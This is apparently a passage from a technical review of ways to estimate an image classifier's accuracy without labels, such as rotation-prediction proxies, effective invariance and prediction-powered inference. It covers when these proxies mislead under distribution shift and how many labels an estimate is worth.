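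In this experiment, label-free rotation accuracy was a better guide than labelled ImageNet accuracy for choosing a general-purpose backbone. Across the ImageNet backbones, rotation accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.968 with performance on Pascal object detection, 0.988 with COCO classification and 0.982 with recognising scenes from a few labelled examples. For labelled ImageNet accuracy, the correlations with the same three tasks were 0.936, 0.952 and 0.947.

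Contrastive accuracy, however, did not identify the best backbones. Among backbones each trained with one kind of alteration, the best classifiers had middling contrastive accuracies, while rotation accuracy rose almost linearly with classification accuracy. The difficulty of matching depends on the alterations, so each backbone was in effect tested on a different task. Peng and colleagues had kept the alterations fixed.

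### Why a head trained afterwards gives a fairer comparison

Reed and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with three architectures. The rank correlation was 0.914 for ResNet-18, 0.957 for ResNet-50 and 0.924 for a wider ResNet-50, and it was 0.921 when they pooled all three. Pooling would have lowered the correlation sharply if the architectures' intercepts had differed as much as those of the VGG networks and ResNets seem to under joint training. All three are ResNets, though, so this is an easier test than comparing a VGG network with a DenseNet.

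They also replaced the linear rotation head with a two-layer network. Rotation accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average, but the rank correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.966 to 0.904, which lowers the chance of ordering a random pair of models correctly from about 92% to 87%. They argue that a linear head can only reweight features that the backbone already has, whereas a larger head can learn rotation features of its own, which makes its score a weaker measure of the backbone.

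Joint training makes it even harder to compare models by their proxy scores, because the whole backbone can learn to predict rotation. The score then depends partly on how easily an architecture learns rotation and how it divides its features between rotation and classification. These factors stay fixed when one trained network is tested on different images, so they don't distort that comparison, but they do distort comparisons between networks.

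Some evidence suggests that a linear rotation head and a linear class head use features in similar ways. Reed and colleagues compared the heads' outputs on 32 backbones, measuring how far two heads agree about which images resemble each other. Rotation heads agreed with class heads more than jigsaw or colourisation heads did. However, the highest agreement came from a backbone that classified images at close to chance, so agreement alone does not indicate a good backbone.

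These results don't apply directly to a hospital choosing between finished classifiers. The backbones were trained without class labels, but a classifier trained with labels may discard information about orientation in its last layers, so a good one could get a low rotation score. The main comparisons also used training and test images from the same source, so they don't show whether the ranking holds under distribution shift.

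### Architectures that share no weights

Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020), in *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, compared network designs rather than trained networks. Architecture search automatically chooses a design, including which operations to use and how to connect them, and normally needs labels to score the candidates. They sampled 500 designs from each of two standard collections. They trained every design from scratch on classification, and again from scratch on rotation, jigsaw puzzles or colourisation.

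The rank correlation between classification accuracy and accuracy on the self-supervised task was typically above 0.8 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the first collection, the correlation between self-supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and classification accuracy on ImageNet was also about 0.8. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, which requires labels, had a correlation of 0.90 with ImageNet accuracy, so doing without labels lowered the correlation by only about 0.1.

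The two networks built from one design had no weights in common, so shared features can't explain this correlation. More likely, some designs are easier to train for any image task. The result supports using the proxy to choose a design before training, but it gives little evidence about whether the proxy can rank existing classifiers.

Liu and colleagues' result also complicates the explanation that a linear head is essential. Reed and colleagues cite Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), who trained entire networks on rotation and found that rotation accuracy did not correlate with classification performance across architectures. Liu and colleagues also trained entire networks on rotation, but they found a strong correlation. One possible reason is that designs from one collection follow a common template, so they don't differ in the way VGG networks and ResNets do. The choice of sample may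 matter too. Liu and colleagues took 50 designs from each tenth of the accuracy ranking in the second collection, which guarantees a wide spread, and the correlations there were generally higher.

They then ran a search algorithm with the self-supervised tasks in place of labels. They searched on a larger version of ImageNet, trained the chosen designs on the ordinary one, and got 75.7% accuracy when the search used rotation and 75.9% when it used jigsaw puzzles, colourisation or labels. The difference is within the variation between training runs. But the comparison includes no randomly chosen design, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the search rather than from a collection in which most designs are good.

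### Effective invariance across models

Effective invariance is high when a classifier gives the same confident answer to an upright image and a rotated copy. In 2022, Deng and colleagues measured it for 150 ImageNet models on eight test sets, including sketches, blurred images and artistic renditions. The models ranged from old VGG networks to recent transformers, and 50 had learned from additional images.

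They first transformed accuracy $a$ to $\log(a/(1-a))$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. One passage in the paper reports a Pearson correlation between transformed accuracy and effective invariance above 0.915 on every test set, while another reports it as above 0.840. The correlation was above 0.90 across 90 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 and a larger set of similar photographs. A user can rank models by effective invariance without fitting a line, and choose the one with the highest score.

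The score also correlated with a single model's accuracy across many corrupted versions of ImageNet. The correlation was above 0.93 for three of the ImageNet models and above 0.90 for three more. These shifts are again synthetic and vary widely in severity, so the results don't show how large the estimation errors would be at a new site.

Both parts of the score seem to matter. On the shifted test sets, average confidence alone did not correlate strongly with accuracy across models, and agreement between the two answers alone did worse than the two combined. Models differ in how overconfident they are, so confidence has the same problem of differing intercepts as rotation accuracy. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and a useful score based on it should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 on ordinary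 ImageNet images but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three shifted sets, where effective invariance stayed above 0.90. The divergence can be small just because a model is unsure about both copies.

The ranking was less reliable on the hardest images. On ImageNet-A and strongly blurred images, 83 of the 150 models had accuracy below 20%, and the rank correlation for rotation and a similar greyscale test fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. Most models trained only on ImageNet clustered at low accuracy, while those with more training data did better on both measures. Much of the overall correlation may therefore come from the difference between these groups, which a user could have guessed from the models' training data.

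The way a model is trained can also break the relation between proxy and accuracy. Fourteen ResNet-50 models trained with strong image alterations followed the general trend on ordinary images and artistic renditions, but not on ImageNet-A. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to ignore rotation may not fit the trend either. Such a network would give the same answer at every angle, right or wrong. Its effective invariance could be close to 1, suggesting high accuracy, while a rotation head on the same features scored only 25%, suggesting low accuracy.

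### Learning from models already tested

Fitting a line for every new model is slow. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by learning from models whose accuracy they already know. Their method, MetaEvaluator, uses no self-supervised task. It describes a test set by three distances between the model's features on that set and its features on its training images. One is the Fréchet distance that Deng and Zheng used, and the other two give more weight to rare images and to shifts in particular directions.

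A small neural network $g_\theta$ converts these distances, written SD, into an accuracy estimate:

$$\hat a = g_\theta(\mathrm{SD}, c_m).$$

All models share the weights $\theta$, and each model $m$ has its own list $c_m$ of 512 numbers. Training alternates between adjusting $c_m$ for each reference model and adjusting the shared weights. For a new model, only $c_m$ changes, in about three steps. $c_m$ plays a role similar to the separate slope and intercept in the rotation method, but its starting point is learned from other models.

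This adjustment requires running the new model on labelled reference images, so the method avoids the need for labels only in the target environment. Pham and colleagues generated about 2.5 million such images by editing photographs with a diffusion model, and sampled test sets from them. Preparation takes about three hours. Each new model then takes one or two minutes, compared with roughly three hours for methods that retrain.

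MetaEvaluator had a mean absolute error of 3.76 points on five image classifiers that were not among the reference models. The next best method, which averages the model's accuracy on the most similar labelled test sets, had an error of 9.74 points. Difference of confidences had an error of 16.55 points, far worse than the 5.0 points that Guillory and colleagues found when they used it with a fitted line on natural ImageNet shifts. The two studies used different models and test sets, but the gap is a reason to want an independent comparison before relying on MetaEvaluator's lead.

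The error also depends on how many of the test architectures the reference pool covers. It was 3.06 points when the pool covered at least three quarters of them and 7.47 points when it covered less than a quarter. The estimates are therefore least trustworthy for radically new designs.

Pham and colleagues report the estimates' errors rather than rankings of models, and the average error of 3.76 points is large for choosing between good models. If the errors for two models are independent and follow a bell curve, the estimates rank the models correctly about 93% of the time when their accuracies differ by 10 points, but only about 62% of the time when they differ by 2 points. Errors shared by both models would cancel and improve these odds.

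## Under which shifts does the proxy mislead?

Rotation accuracy misleads when a shift changes how easily a network can orient the images but not how easily it can classify them, or the other way round. For example, extra photographs of balls make the estimate too low, and animals that the classifier never learned make it too high. Users can detect some of these failures without labels, but not all, because unlabelled images do not determine a classifier's accuracy.

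### Why unlabelled images are not enough

The paper that introduced ATC also contains a proof that no estimator works for every kind of shift. In it, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, imagine an evaluator who knows far more than any real user. This evaluator knows the full distribution of images and labels at the original source, $p_s(x,y)$, and the full distribution of images in the new environment, $p_t(x)$. Only the labels of the new images are unknown. With two classes, the argument runs as follows:

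1. Suppose two labellings, $p(y \mid x)$ and $p'(y \mid x)$, both fit everything the evaluator knows, but differ on some images that occur in the new environment.
2. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever $p$ makes class 1 more likely than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ makes it less likely.
3. This classifier has a higher error rate under $p$ than under $p'$. The difference is the average of $|p(1 \mid x) - p'(1 \mid x)|$ over the new images.
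4. The images and the classifier's answers are the same in both cases, so the evaluator gives the same estimate. In at least one case it is wrong by half the difference or more.

The evaluator can therefore know every classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift allow only one labelling. If they allow two, a particular classifier may still have the same accuracy under both.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose tissue patches look either dark or pale, and a detector classifies the dark ones as tumour. At its original hospital, half the patches contain tumour. Dark patches make up 90% of the tumour patches and 30% of the healthy ones, so the detector is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, 36% of patches are dark.

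| Kind of shift | What stays the same | Patches with tumour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 75% of dark patches and 12.5% of pale ones contain tumour | 35% | 83% |
| Label shift | 90% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy ones are dark | 10% | 72% |

The pictures could be identical under both shifts, so rotation accuracy would be the same too. Even the best single estimate of the classifier's accuracy, 77.5%, would be off by 5.5 points under either shift.

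Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the two classes follow overlapping bell curves. They claim that the two kinds of shift give different error rates for every classifier, but this seems to come from a sign error in their derivation. If the classes are equally common at the source and the classifier's cutoff is halfway between the curves, the two shifts give equal error rates. The general result still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose error rates differ.

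A user who knows which kind of shift has occurred can estimate accuracy by reweighting labelled source images. The weights are $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ under covariate shift and $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ under label shift. But *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the kind of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Its method, which trains a classifier rather than estimating accuracy, avoids having to identify the shift by using two unlabelled collections from the new environment with different class proportions. The user would also need to know those proportions.

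### Limits without any shift

Unlabelled data can be insufficient to estimate accuracy even if the distribution never changes. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies models that may have trained on the labelled examples used to test them. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers on those examples can't tell whether it has learned the task or has only memorised the examples and fails elsewhere.

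Talwar proves that evaluation in this setting works only if a few inputs make up most of the distribution. For classification accuracy, if $k$ examples are enough for an expected error of at most $e$, then some set of $k$ inputs must account for at least $1 - 2e$ of the probability. For example, estimating accuracy from 1,000 images with an expected error of at most 5 points requires that some set of 1,000 images make up at least 90% of what the camera captures. Photographs almost never repeat that often, though questions to a transit company's chatbot may.

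Fresh unlabelled inputs don't remove the problem. Suppose several rules fit all the labelled examples and the model follows one of them. The model gives the same answers whether that rule or another one is correct, so collecting more of its answers can't show whether it makes errors. Talwar concludes that when there are too few labelled examples to determine the rule, unlabelled examples can't make up for the shortage.

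Unlabelled inputs can help if there is a self-corrector, a procedure that queries the model on other inputs to work out how a nearby rule of a known type would answer. The evaluator checks the corrected rule against the labelled examples, then uses unlabelled inputs to measure how often the model differs from it. Talwar's examples are simple mathematical rules, such as whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for photographs. The negative results also assume a model that behaves as badly as possible, and the theory leaves out distribution shift, so it doesn't rule out that rotation accuracy works in ordinary cases.

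### Images with no upright position

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails on images of objects such as balls and aeroplanes, whose rotation even a person may not be able to tell. *Experimenting with Self-Supervision using Rotation Prediction for Image Captioning* (2021) describes the same problem for anything radially symmetric, such as flowers.

The problem is more serious for lymph-node patches. *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Pathology Images with Multi-directional Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2021) explains that the vertical axis of such a patch is arbitrary, whereas in ImageNet images it follows gravity. The paper therefore proposes a self-supervised task in which a model predicts the centre of a patch from its surroundings. That task, or contrastive matching, may suit tissue better than rotation prediction, but the paper uses it to learn features, not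 to estimate accuracy.

If no image has an upright position, rotation accuracy should stay near 25% on every synthetic test set. The fitted line then has no meaningful slope, so for any new hospital it gives roughly the average accuracy of the synthetic sets, however accurate the classifier actually is there. A user can detect this problem before deployment, without class labels, by measuring rotation accuracy on images from the original source.

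Collections with only some ambiguous images are harder to judge. The fitted line already accounts for these images if their share stays the same, but if it grows, rotation accuracy falls and the estimate is too low. For example, the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. If a network could only guess between two angles for these five digits but oriented the others perfectly, its rotation accuracy would be 75% when all digits are equally common. It would be lower on a collection with many zeros and ones, even if every digit were legible.

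Aerial photographs seem to have no upright position, but *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022) describes studies that trained networks on rotation and scene classification together. Rotation prediction can therefore be useful for training on such images, though this doesn't show that the rotation score tracks classification accuracy. The network might predict rotation from shadows, which point the same way in pictures taken at the same time of day.

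### Images that are already tilted

Suppose a wildlife camera is mounted sideways, so every picture is turned by 90 degrees. A rotation head that predicts orientation perfectly will be 90 degrees off on every copy. Its rotation accuracy will be 0%, below the 25% it would get by guessing, so the estimate of the classifier's accuracy will be much too low. This failure is easy to detect without labels because the wrong answers are all off by the same angle, and the user can fix it by turning the pictures back.

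Rotation is harder to deal with when only some images are turned. Suppose a fifth of the images are on their side and the rest are like the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. For DenseNet-40-12, rotation accuracy falls from 91.3% to about 73.6%, which lowers the estimate from the earlier illustrative line to about 72%. But the classifier's true accuracy would be about 76% even if it got every turned image wrong, so the estimate is too low regardless of how many it gets right.

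Correcting the pictures with orientation data recorded by the camera would be better than turning each one to the angle that the rotation head predicts is upright. Using the head's predictions would not solve the problem, because the rotation accuracy measured afterwards would partly measure the head's agreement with its own earlier predictions, and would tend to be too high.

Slight tilts may do less harm, because Deng and colleagues included tilts among the alterations used to fit the line. However, rotating a square image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees cuts off its corners and leaves blank areas. Photos from a tilted camera have no such blank areas, so the line may not account for real tilt.

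Predicting an image's rotation relative to the original image would avoid the problem, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how anyone held the camera. In *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2020), this version of the task worked better than ordinary rotation prediction for adapting a classifier to new images, but the experiment did not test it as a way to estimate accuracy. The task might also be too easy, since a network could compare edges in the original and the rotated copy without recognising anything.

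### Orientation cues that survive

A network can sometimes tell how an image has been rotated without recognising what is in it. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) demonstrates this on CIFAR-10 images with added marks that indicate direction. The marks let a network solve the rotation task without learning about objects, and its features were then poor for classification. A second network, called a lens, learned to alter the images to make rotation harder to predict. It removed the marks, and the features became much better for classification.

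In ordinary photographs, the sky or a printed caption could play the same role. If the animals at a new site are too distant to identify but the horizon is clear, rotation accuracy stays high while classification accuracy falls, and the estimate is too high. In the earlier model with separate shares of usable images, the estimate for DenseNet-40-12 is about 17 points too high if 90% of the images are usable for rotation but only 70% for classification. Surviving orientation cues may also be one reason the rotation proxy did so badly on ImageNet-A, whose photographs may still be easy to orient.

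Changes in texture may cause a similar error. In *Image Enhanced Rotation Prediction for Self-Supervised Learning*, Yamaguchi, Kanai and colleagues (2019) report that rotation prediction captures the shapes of objects but hardly their textures. This fits the earlier example of blur that removes a dog's coat texture but leaves its outline. They also trained the network to predict how a program had enhanced each image, for example by sharpening it, which improved the features on several benchmarks, including ImageNet. The score on that task might reveal lost texture, but they did not use it to estimate accuracy.

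Users can detect some of these failures when they fit the line. If the synthetic alterations spoil the objects but leave the cue intact, classification and rotation accuracy will correlate poorly across the synthetic sets. Users will miss the failure if the alterations spoil both the objects and the cue but the new environment spoils only the objects. One possible check is to cover the objects and measure rotation accuracy again. If rotation accuracy hardly falls, the network is relying on the background.

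Cropping is another remedy. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Computer Vision Tasks* (2019) uses rotated crops for training because full images could lead to a trivial solution of the rotation task. When a crop contains no sky or caption, the network has to rely on other cues, which may still not come from the object.

### A changed class mix

Rotation accuracy can also change just because the mix of classes does, since some classes are easier to orient than others. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gets 90% of cars and 90% of balls right, but its rotation accuracy is 95% on cars and 55% on balls.

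| Mix of cars and balls | Classification accuracy | Rotation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 90% | 75% |
| 20:80 | 90% | 63% |

With a slope of 1.28, the 12-point fall in rotation accuracy lowers the estimate by about 15 points, although the classifier is as accurate as before. A shift to 80% cars would raise the estimate by the same amount, again with no change in the classifier's true accuracy.

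More generally, let $\pi_k$ and $\pi'_k$ be the old and new shares of class $k$, and $\rho_k$ and $a_k$ the rotation and classification accuracy on that class. If these accuracies stay the same, the change in mix adds

$$\sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)(w_1\rho_k - a_k)$$

to the estimate's error. A user can compute $w_1\rho_k - a_k$ for every class on labelled images from the original source. If the values are similar, a change in the mix does little harm. If they differ widely, as for cars and balls, the estimate is at risk.

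The classifier's predictions can also reveal the new mix. In the 20:80 mix, the classifier above labels 74% of the images as balls, because it labels 90% of the balls correctly and mistakes 10% of the cars for balls. If $b$ is the unknown share of balls, then $0.9b + 0.1(1-b) = 0.74$, so $b = 0.8$. With many classes, the same calculation uses a table of how often the classifier confuses each class with every other.

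*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* instead adjusts the estimated class mix after each image. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it consistently did better than expectation-maximisation, a standard method for finding the class mix that makes the new data most likely. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) presents a method that keeps revising its estimate as images arrive in a stream. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its estimates were up to 12% closer to the true mix than those of earlier methods, measured by KL divergence, and up to 40% closer when it could use all the images at once.

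Once the new mix is known, the user can refit the line on synthetic sets with the same mix. But if only the mix has changed, the user doesn't need rotation accuracy, because the classification accuracy is $\sum_k \pi'_k a_k$.

These methods assume that images within each class look the same as before. Suppose the mix of cars and balls is still equal, but blur now makes the classifier mistake 30% of cars for balls. It then calls 60% of the images balls, and the calculation above gives 62.5% balls instead of 50%. Adjusting the accuracy estimate for this false change in the mix would add a new error.

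### Classes absent from training

Classes missing from the training data tend to make the estimate too high, unless the new objects are hard to orient. A classifier trained only on deer and foxes will misclassify every badger, but its rotation head may still predict correctly how the picture was rotated. If a fifth of the pictures at a new site show badgers and the head does as well on them as on the other animals, the estimate stays at 95% while true accuracy falls from 95% to 76%.

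Deng and colleagues suggest rejecting such pictures with an out-of-distribution detector, which flags images unlike the training data. The estimate then covers only the remaining pictures. In the badger example, perfect rejection leaves an estimate of 95%, which is correct for a system that also withholds its answer on rejected pictures. If the system still classifies them, its overall accuracy is 76%. A poor detector might reject difficult pictures of deer and keep some of badgers.

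*On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation* notes that, in real use, unknown classes may far outnumber known ones. In its experiments, two competing methods got worse as the share of unknown classes grew, because they could not recognise the unknown images. Rejection may therefore be least reliable when the share of unknown classes is large, which is also when users need it most.

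Subpopulation shifts, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog, cause a related problem. Garg and colleagues measured estimation errors for a DenseNet-121 on the four collections mentioned earlier, with both familiar and new subclasses. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points after they calibrated the network on data from its original source.

| Collection | Difference of confidences, familiar | Difference of confidences, new | ATC, familiar | ATC, new |
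|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.47 | 21.22 | 4.19 | 6.63 |
| Entity-30 | 13.46 | 25.42 | 7.64 | 10.57 |
| Living-17 | 10.14 | 25.73 | 4.21 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26 | 15.58 | 29.31 | 10.26 | 18.26 |

Both estimators did worse on new subclasses in all four collections. On Living-17, the difference of confidences had an error of 24.41 points on new subclasses. Fitting a line on familiar subclasses reduced this to 13.26, but ATC's error was 10.22 without a fitted line. Garg and colleagues did not test rotation. Xie and colleagues found high correlations for rotation on these collections, but those don't show whether a line fitted on familiar subclasses would still work on new ones.

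### Changed labels

The new clinical guideline in the earlier example changes neither the images nor the network, so rotation accuracy and the estimate based on it stay the same. If the guideline reverses the labels of 10% of the patches and the classifier had been right on all of those patches, true accuracy falls by 10 points and the estimate is too high. The estimate would be too low if the new labels matched the classifier's answers more often than the old ones did.

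No estimator that uses only the images can detect a change in the labeling guideline, whichever self-supervised task it relies on. The user has to learn about the change from the people who apply the guideline, or obtain some new labels.

### Population changes and data faults

A shift can come from a change in what the data describe or from a fault in recording them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows that confusing the two can make an estimate worse than assuming no change. Its example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Lower recorded activity may mean customers are using the service less and are more likely to leave. But it may also mean a database failed to match some customers with their activity and recorded zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

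The experiment simulated both causes and compared two estimators. Importance weighting reweights the labelled records and suits a changed population. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and reuses the old record's label, so it suits a recording fault that leaves the true outcome unchanged. The table gives the average error in the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that are correct with the share of actual cancellations the model finds.

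| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed database match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well only when its assumption about the cause was right, and neither did well when both causes were present. The proposed remedy is to monitor the data pipeline for faults, then reproduce both any fault found and the population change on labelled reference data. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

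These experiments used customer records, but the distinction also applies to the rotation line. Deng and colleagues' synthetic sets for CIFAR-10 and COCO reuse the same photographs, so they resemble images with faults such as blur or a wrong colour setting rather than images of a new population of animals or patients. Before fitting the line, a user could check the camera's settings, apply any fault they find to labelled images from the original source, and resample those images to match the estimated class mix. The synthetic sets would then be more like the new environment, but they still wouldn't include new kinds of object or reveal a change in what the labels mean.

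## How many labels is the estimate worth, and how could it be used in practice?

For a single new environment, labelling a small random sample is usually better than estimating accuracy from rotation prediction. On five of the six real test sets from 2021, the rotation estimate was about as accurate as an estimate from 15 to 140 labels. A proxy is more useful when there are too many environments to label, when they keep changing, or when correct labels arrive late. It can also improve the estimate from a small labelled sample.

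### Converting an error into a number of labels

Suppose a user picks $n$ images at random from the new environment, labels them and counts how many the classifier gets right. If its true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of the result is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Setting this equal to an estimator's typical error $e$ gives the number of labels that would do equally well:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

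The table applies this formula to the errors Deng and colleagues reported. For the three photograph sets, it uses their joint RMSE and average accuracy.

| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Error of the rotation estimate (points) | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 65.52 | 12.42 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.15 | 3.74 | 75 |
| Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet | 88.96 | 2.68 | 137 for each set |
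| SVHN | 23.06 | 1.78 | 560 |

These numbers are very uncertain because they rest on so few test sets. If the line's errors average zero and follow a bell curve, the single error on CIFAR-10.1 is compatible with a value between less than one label and about 375. The errors on the three photograph sets are compatible with 10 to 430 labels. SVHN and USPS share a classifier and a line, but their estimates are worth 560 and 15 labels. The contrastive estimate for CIFAR-10.1 was off by 0.49 points, but it was for a different classifier, whose true accuracy was 80.80%. By the same formula, that estimate would be worth about 6,500 labels, more than three times the number of images in the collection.

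Rotation looks worse in larger comparisons. On the natural ImageNet shifts, rotation heads on frozen features estimated accuracy with an average error of 11.5 points, which a random sample would need at most about 12 labels to match. The fitted difference of confidences had an error of 5.0 points, which would take at most about 64 labels to match.

A labelled sample also gives a usable margin of error, whereas a user of the regression line doesn't know how far the new environment is from that line. New labels also reflect any change in the labelling guideline, which no proxy can detect. But the sample has to be random. If a technician skips the blurred slides because they are tedious to label, the measured accuracy will probably be too high.

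### When labels are too expensive

A pathologist who needs 30 seconds per patch can label 137 patches in a little over an hour, which is less work than training a rotation head and fitting a line. But checking 100 hospitals every month this way would take about 164,000 labels a year, or 1,370 hours of work, while the rotation method needs only computation for each further check once the line is fitted.

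Some labels are slow to obtain no matter how much money is spent. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* explains that radar operators often can't verify a target in real time, because they don't know when it will appear or where it will go. They may have to check echoes by hand, compare them with other sources or analyse them afterwards. By then the sea conditions may have changed, making the labels out of date.

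Even with many sites, it makes sense to label images at a few of them to measure the line's error. Suppose a user labels 100 images at each of 20 sites, and the labelled accuracies differ from the line's estimates by 5 points (root mean square). With accuracy near 88%, sampling error in the labelled accuracies accounts for about 3.2 points. The line's typical error is then about $\sqrt{5^2 - 3.2^2} = 3.8$ points. This takes 2,000 labels, but the user no longer has to guess the error from six public test sets.

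### Correcting the line with a few labels

Deng and colleagues suggested using a few labelled images to adjust the line's estimate. The obvious adjustment, shifting the line up or down until it agrees with the labels, achieves nothing in a single environment, because the shifted estimate equals the accuracy on the labelled images.

A partial correction does help. If the line's estimate $\hat a$ is worth $m$ labels and the user has $n$ real ones with an average accuracy of $\bar y$, the best weighted average is

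$$\frac{m\,\hat a + n\,\bar y}{m+n},$$

and it is as precise as $m+n$ labels. With $m = 75$ and $n = 100$, the typical error at 88% accuracy falls from 3.2 to 2.4 points. The formula assumes that the line's errors average zero across environments. Four of the six estimates in 2021 were too high, so a user should first subtract any average error found at the audited sites.

A full correction can be useful if the user applies it to later data. For example, a hospital could label 1,000 slides in January, calculate how far the classifier's accuracy lies above or below the line, and add that difference to each later estimate. This works as long as the difference has a permanent cause, such as the plain backgrounds of USPS digits, but replacing the scanner could make the correction wrong.

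### Prediction-powered estimation

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines labels with a score for each individual image. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right about image $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $f_i$ be an automatic guess at $y_i$, such as the classifier's confidence. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled images from the same environment, the estimate is

$$\hat a = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right).$$

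The original method uses $\lambda = 1$, while $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary labelled average. Suppose the classifier gets 80% of 100 labelled images right, with an average confidence of 86% on those images and 84% on 10,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled images were apparently a little easier than the rest, so PPI with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the estimate to 78%. The classifier's overconfidence cancels out here because it raises both confidence averages. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, as long as the labelled images are a random sample.

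Bad scores can still make it noisier. With plenty of unlabelled images, its variance is that of $y - \lambda f$ divided by $n$. Let $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of $y$ and $f$, and $\rho$ their correlation. Then PPI with $\lambda = 1$ beats the labelled average only if $\rho > \sigma_f/(2\sigma_y)$. The best weight is $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which gives a variance of

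$$\frac{\sigma_y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

With the scores, $n$ labels are therefore worth as much as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without them. A correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ adds only 10% to the effective number of labels, 0.5 adds a third, and about 0.7 doubles it.

This correlation is across individual images in one environment, unlike the 0.977 that Deng and colleagues found across whole test sets. Nobody seems to have published it for rotation. Sun and colleagues found that the fifth of images with the highest rotation loss contained most of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of images and that fifth contains 60% of its mistakes, the correlation between being in that fifth and being misclassified is 0.33, and 100 labels give as precise an accuracy estimate as about 112 would alone. If the fifth contained every mistake, 100 labels would be as good as 180.

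In practice the user doesn't know the best $\lambda$. A later version, PPI++, estimates it from the labelled images and, with enough labels, provably never does worse than the labelled average. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse with few labels, which is when people most want help, because errors in estimating $\lambda$ add noise. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats the labelled average only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100.

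Using the same labels both to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate accuracy also biases the estimate and tends to make its confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in half, choosing $\lambda$ on each half for use on the other, and averaging the two results removes the bias, but it raises the required correlation to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, or 0.35 for 20 labels. Right-or-wrong answers don't follow a bell curve, so these thresholds are only a guide for classification accuracy. Mani and colleagues also derive exact results for such answers, and these results depend on how often the automatic score is right. They note that survey statisticians have long used both estimators under other names.

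### Letting the data decide how much to trust the score

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, test whether a model's error rate is below a target $\alpha$, instead of estimating the rate itself. Their method starts with a stake of 1 and bets, case by case, that errors will be rarer than the target. After $n$ labelled cases the stake is

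$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - b_i(q_i - \alpha)\bigr),$$

where $b_i$ is the size of the bet and $q_i$ is the error on case $i$, corrected with automatic scores as in PPI. The method approves the model once the stake reaches $1/\delta$, which limits the chance of approving a model that misses the target to $\delta$. For a 10% limit, the stake has to grow tenfold. The method runs several versions with different weights $\lambda$ side by side and moves the stake towards those that are winning.

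In a simulation with a true error rate of 10% and a target of 12%, the method's weight settled at about 0.9 when the automatic scorer was right 99% of the time, 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and 0 when it was right 70% of the time. A scorer that is right 70% of the time is of little use here because errors are rare. It correctly flags errors in 7% of all cases but wrongly flags another 27%.

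Park and colleagues then used 100 to 300 human-labelled questions to find the most compressed version of a language model that lost at most 10% in performance. A larger language model served as the automatic scorer. With an accurate scorer, their method found smaller acceptable models than labels alone or PPI with $\lambda = 1$. With the least accurate scorer, it did about as well as labels alone. They prove that the method never needs more labels than either alternative if $\delta$ is sufficiently small. Approval takes many labels when $\delta$ is that small, so this result doesn't contradict what Mani and colleagues found for small samples.

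### Evaluating several classifiers together

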